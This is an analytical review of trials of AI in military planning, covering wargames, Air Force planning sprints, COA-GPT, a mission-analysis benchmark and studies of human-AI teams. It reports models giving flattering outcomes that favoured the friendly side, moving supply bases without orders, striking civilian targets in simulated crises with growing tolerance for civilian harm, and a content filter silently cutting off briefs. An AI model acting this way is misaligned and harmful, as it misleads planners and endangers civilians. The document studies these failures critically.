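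The system ran on Vantage, an Army data platform. The builders gave a language model the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of how likely a missile was to destroy a target. They laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map so that the model could refer to places without interpreting the map image. The planners entered each action in a spreadsheet in a fixed format, giving the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose.

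Each turn followed the same sequence:

1. The staff sections entered their units' actions in the spreadsheet.
2. An operator sent those rows to the model with a short prompt.
3. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, with tables of losses, new positions, supplies and intelligence.
4. The officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the result, queried anything doubtful and corrected it.
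5. They started the next turn.

Each turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups playing without AI completed two at most. The article calls this a fivefold increase, but it gives nine as the number both groups completed "in total" and doesn't make clear whether they played one shared game or two separate ones. If they played separately, each group averaged four or five turns, a little more than twice as many as the best group without AI. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an official Army account, adds to the uncertainty by comparing the nine turns with an average of two per exercise *day*.

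The claim that nine turns became the equivalent of 900 is weaker. It rests on Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with different random draws to show the range of possible results. From a hundred draws in one turn, a staff can learn that it might lose between 20 and 30 per cent of its ships. But the staff still made only one decision in that turn, so it has not had the practice of playing a hundred turns.

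In the sixth turn, the model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics team hadn't noticed. This is the article's best example of the tool helping a staff see a problem. A group that finished only two turns would not have reached that point. A well-kept spreadsheet of fuel deliveries and consumption might also have revealed the shortage, so a fair comparison would give the unaided groups one.

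The article also reports that officers using AI identified 40 per cent more risks and branches (planned alternatives in case events go differently) than the groups without it. The article doesn't explain who counted them, whether the counter knew which group was which, or how many of the risks were worth a commander's time. A staff that plays more turns will also list more risks. The figure is best ignored until someone publishes the count behind it.

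The officers had to correct the model throughout. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of missile salvos, and they stopped it from moving supply bases that nobody had ordered to move. When the conversation outgrew the context window, they had to brief the model again. The schedule left little time for these corrections. Reading 1,200 words takes about five minutes at an ordinary pace, but the meeting to check them lasted at most a minute and a half. The officers may have read the results before they met, but the article gives no count of the errors they found or missed.

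The students had two hours of AI instruction before the game. Hauck quotes Regina Ebell, one of the student builders, as saying that the most valuable lesson was to refine a question repeatedly instead of accepting the first answer. This is the right habit for a centaur, but nobody tested whether the other players acquired it. An instructor could have questioned them about their plan the next morning and compared their answers with those of officers from the groups without AI.

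### A flattering umpire and a hidden assumption

Another Leavenworth trial looked more closely at how to instruct the umpire. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and two students from one staff group describe using a large model to wargame two courses of action. The model's context window held a million tokens, about eight times as many as in the November game.

For the first course of action, the staff gave the model a detailed list of everything friendly forces were doing. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, so the staff had to keep intervening. For the second, they ran two copies of the model in parallel, giving one the same kind of detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the copy with the shorter prompt far more realistic.

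The authors think the detailed prompt constrained the model's reasoning. It may also have biased the outcome, since a prompt with a page about friendly actions and a few lines about the enemy encourages the model to write one in which the friendly side does well. The staff themselves judged which result was "more realistic", and they knew which prompt had produced each one. The evidence that the model errs toward optimism is more convincing than the evidence for the proposed fix, because the November players also had to correct optimistic results. Such optimism is a problem in a wargame, whose purpose is to find out where a plan could fail.

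In the third turn of this trial, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the battalion at 75 per cent of its combat power and cut the enemy to 40 per cent. The officers thought this result was far too good for the battalion. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's answer cited the battalion's air and artillery support. The officers then realised they had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect.

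They reran the turn with different levels of support:

| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The rerun supports the model's explanation, because the result changed when the support changed, so the explanation was not just a story added afterwards. But despite the paper's claim, the rerun doesn't prove that the model's logic was sound, and it can't show that any of the four percentages is right. A model inventing plausible numbers would also make the battalion weaker as its support got worse. Checking the size of the effect would require an independent combat model or records of real battles.

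Even so, this is the clearest case in these exercises of AI improving a staff's understanding. The officers disagreed with the 75 per cent figure, asked why, changed one factor at a time and discovered what they had been assuming. This was useful whether or not the figure was correct, but they would have learned nothing from it if they had simply accepted or dismissed it.

### A river crossing under an AI corps

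The same instructor, Thad Weist, later described a larger exercise in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, which had to cross a river and pass through another unit's lines. A real division works under a corps, and the college had one person to play that role, a medical service officer with little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection.

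Vantage used the corps order, doctrine and the division's own briefing slides to generate reports on the enemy, damage assessments and updates from neighbouring divisions. When the instructors simulated a sister division falling twelve hours behind, the model generated two new intelligence questions about a gap that might open between the two units. It also placed new enemy rocket systems near the crossing sites and added a wave of refugees to the division's rear area, which gave specialists work to do.

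This use fits the centaur idea unusually well because the AI filled in for missing role-players while the students still had to plan the crossing. A false report from the AI corps is less dangerous than a false fuel figure in a plan, because real headquarters also send false reports and a staff needs practice in questioning them. Weist points out that a battalion could rehearse this way at its home base without waiting for its higher headquarters to be free. If AI lets a staff practice five crossings a year instead of one, its officers may well get better at planning without AI.

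A less welcome result was that intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, now averaged 20. Weist presents this as greater depth. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, a three-page summary takes 5 minutes to read and a 20-page one takes 33. If 61 officers each read one summary of the new length instead of the old, they would together spend about 28 more hours reading. Some of them presumably didn't read it, and nobody recorded which pages changed a decision.

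Weist also describes a "compounding effect" in which the model began to project the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead, after the staff had fed its summaries back into it for three days. By then the model had more material to work from, including any errors in its earlier summaries. Weist calls this iterative learning, but a language model doesn't learn from a conversation in the way it learned from its training text. The projection was also easy to get right because, unlike in a real war, the same system was supplying much of the enemy's behaviour.

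Weist himself lists several risks. Damage assessments can be plausible but wrong, staff products can be long and shallow, and officers under time pressure may accept whatever the tool produces. He praises the tool for letting one non-specialist produce guidance on artillery and intelligence, but warns that this advantage may encourage automation bias. The medical officer could issue targeting guidance that he would have struggled to judge. The Marine students had likewise turned to AI most readily in jobs they didn't know.

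### How much a few staff groups can establish

A single well-described exercise can show that something is possible. After the game of 18 July, it is reasonable to believe that a trained staff can lose half an hour to a machine's bad plan, but the game provides almost no evidence of how often this happens. If one team plays and that team anchors, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Even this interval overstates the evidence, because Wilcox and Metcalf chose to write about the team after seeing what it did.

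Having many participants adds little evidence when officers work together, because one confident major can change what fifteen colleagues do. The November wargame had 32 players but only two staff groups, so for most questions about planning the sample is two. The division exercise had 61 students but only one staff. Where colleges had groups working without AI, as in the November game, the accounts don't mention random assignment. The groups with AI included the students who had built the tool, who may have been unusually capable or keen.

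The people who wrote the accounts also had a stake in them, and their findings closely matched their expectations. A Scale AI employee co-wrote the Hermes article. At Leavenworth, instructors and students reported on tools they had made, and the November article ends with a request that the Army make AI wargaming the default in every planning exercise at the college. At the War College, authors who already doubted the technology reported mostly failures.

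Another possible explanation for the split is a difference in method. The War College's planners asked a general tool for a recommendation, while the Leavenworth groups spent days preparing data, grids and prompts, wrote their own courses of action and used AI mainly to test them. To separate the effects of method and expectation, sceptics and enthusiasts would have to run the same exercise together, agree beforehand on what would count as success, and have outsiders score the results.

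In an undated brief on wargaming, Scale AI calls current experiments "fragmented, weakly instrumented" and wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* asks Congress to create a centre that would, among other things, set formal measures of whether wargames work. Scale AI has a commercial interest in more trials, but its proposal would produce much better evidence than further articles by the people who run the wargames. The comparison should also include AI working alone.

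### Why anchoring may outlast the arithmetic

Every model in these exercises is now old. GPT-4o was more than a year old when its output misled the team in July 2025, and stronger systems have since replaced it. Planners reading about Donovan today have to decide which of its problems they should still expect.

The arithmetic failures are the most likely to disappear, because engineers know how to fix them. A model that can use a calculator or write a short program no longer needs to guess a movement time. Within months, the Leavenworth groups found partial remedies for all three of Donovan's failures using only an Army data platform. They supplied tables for missile calculations, a grid for geography, and structured documents for memory, and one group had a context window of a million tokens. Some of these remedies were clumsy, and each depended on someone setting it up properly. Not every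 headquarters will get them at once, as the contract that left Donovan unimproved shows. But a staff can check in an afternoon whether its own tool still makes arithmetic errors by giving it fifty movement problems with known solutions.

Anchoring is different because it happens in the planner. A new model doesn't stop people from anchoring on the first plausible plan they see. It may even strengthen the tendency, since officers have less reason to look beyond a draft with no obvious mistakes, and after a long run of good drafts they learn to see checking as a waste of time.

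In a hypothetical example, an older model produces 100 plans, of which 20 have a serious flaw. The officers distrust the model and catch 80 per cent of the flawed plans, so 4 get through. A better model produces only 5 flawed plans in 100, but the officers are less careful and catch only 20 per cent of them, so 4 still get through. If the officers had stayed as careful as before, only 1 would get through. The gain from a better model depends partly on how people respond to it, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

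Better models could still reduce the harm. If Donovan had accounted for the available resources, the team of 18 July would have anchored on a workable plan, which might be good enough the night before an operation. A tool could also offer three very different options instead of one, or show its options only after the staff has entered its own. But even an excellent first draft can narrow what a staff considers. Officers who start from a sound plan for the northern crossing may never array forces at the southern site. If the enemy then destroys the northern bridge at dawn, they will have to begin that work under fire.

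## Tests that compare machine-made and human-made plans

The military colleges watched officers work with AI but seldom scored the plans. The US Air Force scored plans in September 2025, in a trial its battle lab at Nellis Air Force Base ran in downtown Las Vegas. The best software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were judged viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of theirs were judged viable. An essay in War on the Rocks has since used the result to argue for smaller staffs, so it matters where the two percentages came from.

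### The sprints at Nellis

The trial was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software teams get about two weeks to build and test tools for one part of air battle management. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the third. Six companies and an Air Force team tested their tools with American, Canadian and British operators. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

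An answer might consist of a bomber's route and the tankers, jamming and air-defence suppression it needs. A division's order for a river crossing contains far more. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that generating such options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. He also said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account identifies the raters, explains how they scored a plan, or mentions whether they knew which plans came from machines. War on the Rocks takes "viable and tactically valid" to mean roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. That is a low standard, since a plan can meet it and still be a poor choice.

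The Air Force hasn't published the number of plans either. A score of 97 per cent could mean 32 viable plans out of 33, in which case a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 84 per cent to nearly 100. It could also mean 970 out of 1,000, which would be much stronger evidence.

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Choosing the top scorer after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each had a true viability of 80 per cent and raters scored 20 plans from each, the top tool would score about 91 per cent on average by luck alone. An effect of this size couldn't account for the whole 49-point gap, but the scores of all seven tools would show whether AI in general beat the operators or only one company's tool did.

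That company had also prepared extensively. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Ohlund said the winning company had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages so that its software could use them.

The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with an hour to work on them. Most knew air operations, but they worked without the classified networks and data they normally use. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Unlike the computer, which Ohlund said "does not forget", people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

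So 48 per cent is the score of air specialists on unfamiliar problems, and a practised staff working in its own field would presumably do better. The machine's advantage is still useful, because staffs do have to solve unfamiliar problems quickly. A major who has never planned a river crossing is in much the same position as those specialists.

The 97 per cent appears to apply to the software alone, since Ohlund used it for "machine-generated recommendations". Operators worked with the tools, but Henley gives no separate score for plans they corrected. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her remark is consistent with viability being a low bar, because a plan could be viable and still need a fifth of the work.

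The timings are also imprecise. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines took under a minute and were "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves almost two minutes. Perhaps the 90 per cent figure includes the time operators spent with the tool, which would make it the more useful figure for a staff.

### The weapon that could not see through cloud

The task in the second sprint, in July 2025, was to match weapons to targets. According to Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the ten would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared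 sensor without allowing for cloud.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more favourable account, calling the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". The two accounts could both be true, because people also propose plans that fail. But the article omits the human score, so the claim of parity means little. It does report that a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

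Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in the third sprint, and he took this as a sign that the tools were effective. The plan with the infrared weapon had a different kind of fault, however. The software had left out the weather, though nothing in the plan was invented and the weapon could presumably reach the target.

Weather was also the least realistic part of the third sprint. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people entered events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A tool could therefore have scored 97 per cent without being properly tested on the kind of mistake the software had made in July.

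### What it costs to find the bad plan

Suppose the 97 per cent holds up in a real headquarters and a planner asks for ten plans. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one plan is unviable is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one batch in four. At 70 per cent, the validity of the unadjusted algorithm in the July sprint, the probability is 97 per cent, and three plans in ten will be bad on average.

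Errors from the same software are unlikely to be independent. If a tool ignores cloud cover in one plan, it may ignore it in all ten. In the extreme case, all ten plans would be bad in 3 per cent of batches and good in the rest. The planner would find bad plans in fewer batches, but comparing the ten plans in a bad batch would not help her, because they would all have the same flaw.

Checking every plan takes a lot of time. If an experienced officer needs ten minutes to check a plan's fuel, weather and weapons, ten plans take her 100 minutes, more than five times as long as the human teams took to produce theirs. In the July sprint, two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, checking one company's 300 or so solutions to a single problem would take about five hours.

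A sensible planner would check one plan at a time and stop at the first that works. When a share p of plans is viable, she needs 1/p checks on average. With ten-minute checks, and enough plans to choose from, the average time to a checked plan is

- machine: 1 + 10/0.97 ≈ 11 minutes
- people: 19 + 10/0.48 ≈ 40 minutes

By this calculation the machine is comfortably faster, even including the time someone spends checking its work. But the calculation leaves out data preparation. If a team spends four hours cleaning data and then uses it to solve 20 problems, the preparation adds 12 minutes to each and the machine is still faster, but for a staff with a single urgent problem it adds the full four hours.

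It also assumes that the officer finds every flaw in ten minutes. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct, and nothing in a finished plan will prompt her to ask about the weather. The Air Force could test this assumption at little expense by planting known flaws in a few machine-made plans and timing how long operators take to find them.

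### How COA-GPT builds and scores a plan

The Army's best-documented system is COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested it on a problem very like the major's. In their scenario, a force has to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy on the far side and seize an objective. They built it in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy computer game, with 16 friendly units against 17 hostile ones. The system works in five steps:

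1. Standing instructions tell the language model to act as a commander's assistant. They include a template for the answer and a few sentences of doctrine, which list the forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and penetration) and the basic types of attack and defence.
2. The user supplies the mission, the positions of the bridges, and a list of every unit with its type and coordinates. One version also takes a map image.
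3. The model writes a plan within seconds. It names the plan, summarises the strategy and gives every friendly unit one command, either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.
4. The user sees the plan as a sketch with a short summary, comments on it in ordinary language, and receives a revised plan.
5. Once the user approves, the game plays the plan out and calculates a score.

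The score adds 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. Losing one friendly unit to destroy one enemy unit therefore leaves the score unchanged. A commander short of soldiers would reject that trade, so the formula includes a judgement about losses that she should make. The published formula lists no points for seizing the objective, which was the mission.

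Goecks and Waytowich used versions of GPT-4 to generate five plans for each variant of their system, COA-GPT, and played each plan ten times. After human feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI systems trained specially for the scenario. Its best variant scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones.

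These results come from outdated models, but the design of the test is still instructive. The human expert played the game live with a mouse and keyboard for 15 rounds, redirecting units throughout, and never wrote a plan. COA-GPT's units followed their opening command until the end. This put COA-GPT at a disadvantage, and Goecks and Waytowich suggest it may explain the heavier losses. The test therefore compared a plan with a person's skill at controlling units. The enemy did no planning either, since it held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol.

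Each variant had fifty runs, but the game is mostly deterministic, so most of the variation came from the five plans. For judging how well the system plans, the effective sample size is closer to five than to fifty.

The researchers gave the same feedback on every plan. In the first message, they told COA-GPT to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, they reserved one bridge for the scout and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. Average scores rose after these messages, and the results varied less. By then, much of the improved plan had come from the researchers, so the experiment mainly shows that the model could carry out a good instruction, which is useful to a planner who already has an idea. The smaller variation may also be a reason for caution, because five plans given the same advice would naturally become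 more alike.

COA-GPT has since moved from the computer game to a field experiment. From 17 to 29 July 2026 it was part of the Army's Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. An Army article on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, says that leaders at several levels can now direct its AI agents by drawing on a shared map. The article says the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but includes no data on how soldiers performed with it. The laboratory calls COA-GPT a testbed and still lists the mental skills planners will need as a research question.

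Other research groups mostly compare one machine with another. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents plan together and a simulated opponent attacks their plan. It reports 19.4 per cent better mission success than a single language model planning in one step. This is evidence for dividing the work among agents, but it doesn't show whether a human staff would have done better than either. A South Korean paper, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), proposes another design and attributes the shortage of published tests of complete planning systems to secrecy and commercial restrictions.

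### What the models leave out

Mission analysis comes before any course of action, and a staff that misreads the problem there will carry the mistake through every later step. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models on mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a real joint staff receives. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted. Each model had to write a mission analysis brief of at most 3,000 words.

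The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, such as whether the brief noticed the tension between protecting civilians now and a possible later order to change the regime. Most items are things a good brief should contain, and the rest are specific mistakes. Each has a weight for its importance, up to 9, and the main score is

S = (weights of requirements met − weights of mistakes made) ÷ weights of all requirements

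A brief that earns 60 of 100 possible points but loses 9 points for treating a rumour as fact would score 0.51. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.574. Its lead over the next few models may be chance, because the margins of error are wide.

The models met 58 per cent of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that required inferring something no document stated. They were good at carrying forward the limits that higher headquarters had imposed (72 per cent). They were worst at working out what information the commander would need before deciding (31 per cent) and what decisions lay ahead (38 per cent). Giving the models more reasoning time didn't reliably improve their results.

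About 60 per cent of the failures were plain omissions, and under 2 per cent were wrong or unsupported statements. In one case, the source document named seven partner governments, and the brief replaced the names with "willing regional partners". A reader would find nothing wrong with that phrase, but an officer planning where aircraft may land needs the seven names.

The infrared weapon at Nellis was the same sort of fault. A reviewer can check a false sentence against its source, but to notice a missing one she needs her own idea of what belongs in the brief, and working that out is most of mission analysis. The result also raises a concern about the Marine Corps trial, in which students used the tool most at this step and may have got a good summary but missed the inferences.

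A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, without explanation, in every brief on one crisis and in four of the five on another. A staff that depends on such a tool should find out beforehand which missions it cannot be used to plan.

No planners wrote briefs for comparison, so the 62 per cent does not show whether a human staff would score higher or lower. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that one human brief takes a team a week or more, and they used the experts' time to write requirements instead. A language model graded the briefs. On a sample, its verdicts matched the majority of four qualified planners 78 per cent of the time, but the planners agreed only moderately with each other (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning tools to the Pentagon. The documents, requirements and graded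 briefs are public, so a war college could obtain the missing human scores by having its students write briefs from the same documents.

### Plans that would break the law

A complete and workable plan can still be illegal. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which three models from 2024 and 2025 chose targets over several turns. All three at some point attacked civilian objects, which violates the legal principle of distinction between civilian and military targets. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

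Newer models may behave better or worse, so these rates shouldn't guide a purchase today. Differences between models are more likely to last. A headquarters that changes supplier may unintentionally change how much civilian harm its draft plans allow. Drinkall argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing a legal and moral risk.

Tolerance for civilian harm also grew during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 on Drinkall's scale in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A single-question test would show only a tool's early behaviour. A staff uses the tool for days, so a test before adoption should last at least as long as a planning cycle.

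Drinkall compared models with each other and did not claim that any answer was objectively correct. Other studies have compared models with human experts, including a 2024 study of wargame behaviour by Lamparth and colleagues, which predates all of today's leading models. Such studies can show that a model strikes sooner than officers do. They can't show whether the model or the officers were right, because experts also disagree with each other and the decisions aren't tested in a real war.

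### Officers and software together

Nearly all of these tests compare a machine with people or with another machine. The score of a centaur, which pairs a person with a machine, can't be worked out from their separate scores. Suppose an officer reviews 100 machine plans, repairs two thirds of the bad ones and spoils 5 per cent of the good ones. If 70 of the plans were viable to begin with, her review raises the total to about 86, but if 97 were viable, it lowers the total to about 94. Human partners eventually became a hindrance in chess too.

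The Air Force has come closest to testing machine-made plans against human-made ones. According to the Department of War, the final demonstrations of the July 2025 sprint compared people alone with people using the software, and a human-performance unit recorded the operators' workload. But the published figures mostly cover the machines' output and omit the workload results. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further sprint that compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, but gives no figures.

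In May 2026 the Air Force chained three kinds of software tool to identify possible actions against a target, match weapons to them and build the course of action. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, with the tool, it finished five or six in that time. These figures describe people and software working together, but the team had also had a week's practice by then, and Henley doesn't report how many of the extra plans were viable. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way.

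None of these tests measured whether the planners understood the plans. Sochia's team went from about an hour per tasking to about ten minutes, so it could make six plans in the time it used to spend on one. Its members may have understood the sixth plan as well as they used to understand that single plan. The Air Force could have checked by asking them to explain one of the six from memory.

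## Experiments and surveys on how people use AI advice

The Air Force has published little about how well officers plan with AI software, but civilian researchers have run many experiments comparing human-AI pairs with a person or an AI working alone. The participants are mostly students, online workers and professionals such as doctors. They sort images, solve puzzles or write short texts, which are much smaller tasks than writing an operation order. The results still matter to a major who has to approve a four-page draft, because they show how often people notice that an AI's answer is wrong and how well they work after they lose access to it.

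### Do pairs beat their members?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, so the researchers could check whether people working with AI did better than people alone, and whether they met the harder standard of beating both people alone and AI alone.

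They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. The pairs beat people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI above about 74 per cent of people without it. But the pairs did worse than their better member, by 0.23.

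Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second estimate uses only 171 results, because most of the papers included no test of the AI alone.

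AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a reliability study. The shortfall remains when they exclude the most unusual experiments, but shrinks to 0.20. It may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the better member after both scores were known. When people and AI are about equally good, this favours whichever had a lucky result.

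An officer has to answer for the order, so a commander can't simply choose the AI alone. If he is deciding whether to give his staff the tool, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people alone, and it favours the tool. To find out whether his officers' changes improve the AI's draft, he needs the comparison between people with AI and the AI alone, in which people with AI have done poorly.

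In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better at a task than the AI, human-AI pairs outperformed both members, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one experiment they describe, the AI was 73 per cent accurate on each task. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Similar participants spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

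Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the bridging estimate, where an engineer should check the figure but a major who has never built a bridge probably shouldn't overrule it on instinct. If they are right, the benefit of human review will shrink as models improve, as it did in chess.

The kind of task also seems to matter. In the 2024 analysis, pairs fell short by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when people created open-ended work, but that figure rests on 34 results and could be due to chance. A planning staff creates courses of action and then chooses among them, and the analysis gives some reason to expect more from AI in the creating than in the choosing.

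Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this result as an idea for future experiments. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in their 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one. Given these mixed results, a staff can't assume that explanations will make its officers better reviewers.

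### When review makes a draft better

A short formula gives the point at which an officer's review of machine drafts stops helping. Let *a* be the share of AI drafts that are sound, *d* the share of bad drafts that the reviewer repairs, and *f* the share of sound drafts that she spoils. The sound drafts that survive her review make up a(1 − f) of the total, and the bad drafts that she repairs add (1 − a)d. The share of sound plans after review is therefore

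a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Without her it would have been a, so her review helps only if

d(1 − a) > fa

Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are sound and she spoils 5 per cent of the sound ones, losing 4.5 plans. If she repairs 30 per cent of the ten bad drafts, she gains 3 plans, and the share of sound plans falls from 0.90 to 0.885. If she repairs 60 per cent, she gains 6, and the share rises to 0.915. She breaks even at 45 per cent. These numbers and those in the table, which keeps f at 5 per cent, are illustrative.

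| Sound drafts before review | Bad drafts she must repair to break even |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

If more than about 95 per cent of the drafts are sound, a reviewer who spoils one in twenty of the sound ones will spoil more drafts than she repairs, even if she repairs every bad one.

The model assumes that every plan is either sound or not, that review takes no time, and that d and f stay the same as the drafts get better. Officers may check less carefully after a long run of good drafts, which would lower d. The model also measures only the quality of the plan, but a reviewer who changes nothing may still learn enough to explain the plan to her commander.

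Its most doubtful assumption is that all unsound plans are equally bad. A planner who delays a crossing by half an hour for no good reason has made the plan slightly worse. If she misses that a bridge can't carry tanks, she may lose the tanks. Let L be the harm from a bad draft that gets through and S the harm from spoiling a sound one. Review then reduces the total harm if

d(1 − a)L > faS

If a missed flaw does ten times as much harm as a spoiled draft, the break-even point for a tool that produces sound drafts 90 per cent of the time drops from 45 per cent to 4.5 per cent. A commander can therefore have good reason to insist on review even when it lowers the number of sound plans, if reviewers look for dangerous flaws and leave matters of taste alone.

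The experiment with birds and hotel reviews gives rough estimates of how often people fix an AI's mistakes (f) and spoil its correct answers (d). The AI was wrong on 27 per cent of the birds, and people working with it raised the score from 73 to 90 per cent. Even if they spoiled none of its correct answers, they must have fixed at least 63 per cent of its mistakes (0.17 ÷ 0.27). On the hotel reviews, the score fell from 73 to 69 per cent. If people fixed 30 per cent of the mistakes there, they must have spoiled about 17 per cent of the correct answers. Both d and f change with the subject, so neither is a fixed trait of a reviewer.

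### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how people respond when a language model gives them a wrong answer. In three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted seven puzzles that each suggest an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

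Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot for each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently defend the intuitive wrong answer to the others. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, those with access used the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

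The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves. Participants without AI got only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed the wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. The change in overall accuracy is a better measure. Compared with participants without AI, accuracy was about 25 points higher (71.0 per cent) on puzzles where the chatbot was right and about 14 points lower (31.5 per cent) on those where it was wrong.

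People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 against 65 for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If AI raises officers' confidence whether or not their plans are right, a commander in a briefing has less reason to take an officer's confidence as a sign that she has checked her plan.

The results also allow a test of the review model. Participants rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, sometimes for another wrong answer, so d was at most 0.202. They rejected 7.3 per cent of the right ones, which makes f about 0.073. Rearranging the condition for useful review gives

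a < d ÷ (d + f) = 0.202 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 0.73

If these rates held for other levels of accuracy, people like these who took advice from an AI would be right more often than the AI alone if it was 60 per cent accurate, but less often if it was 90 per cent accurate.

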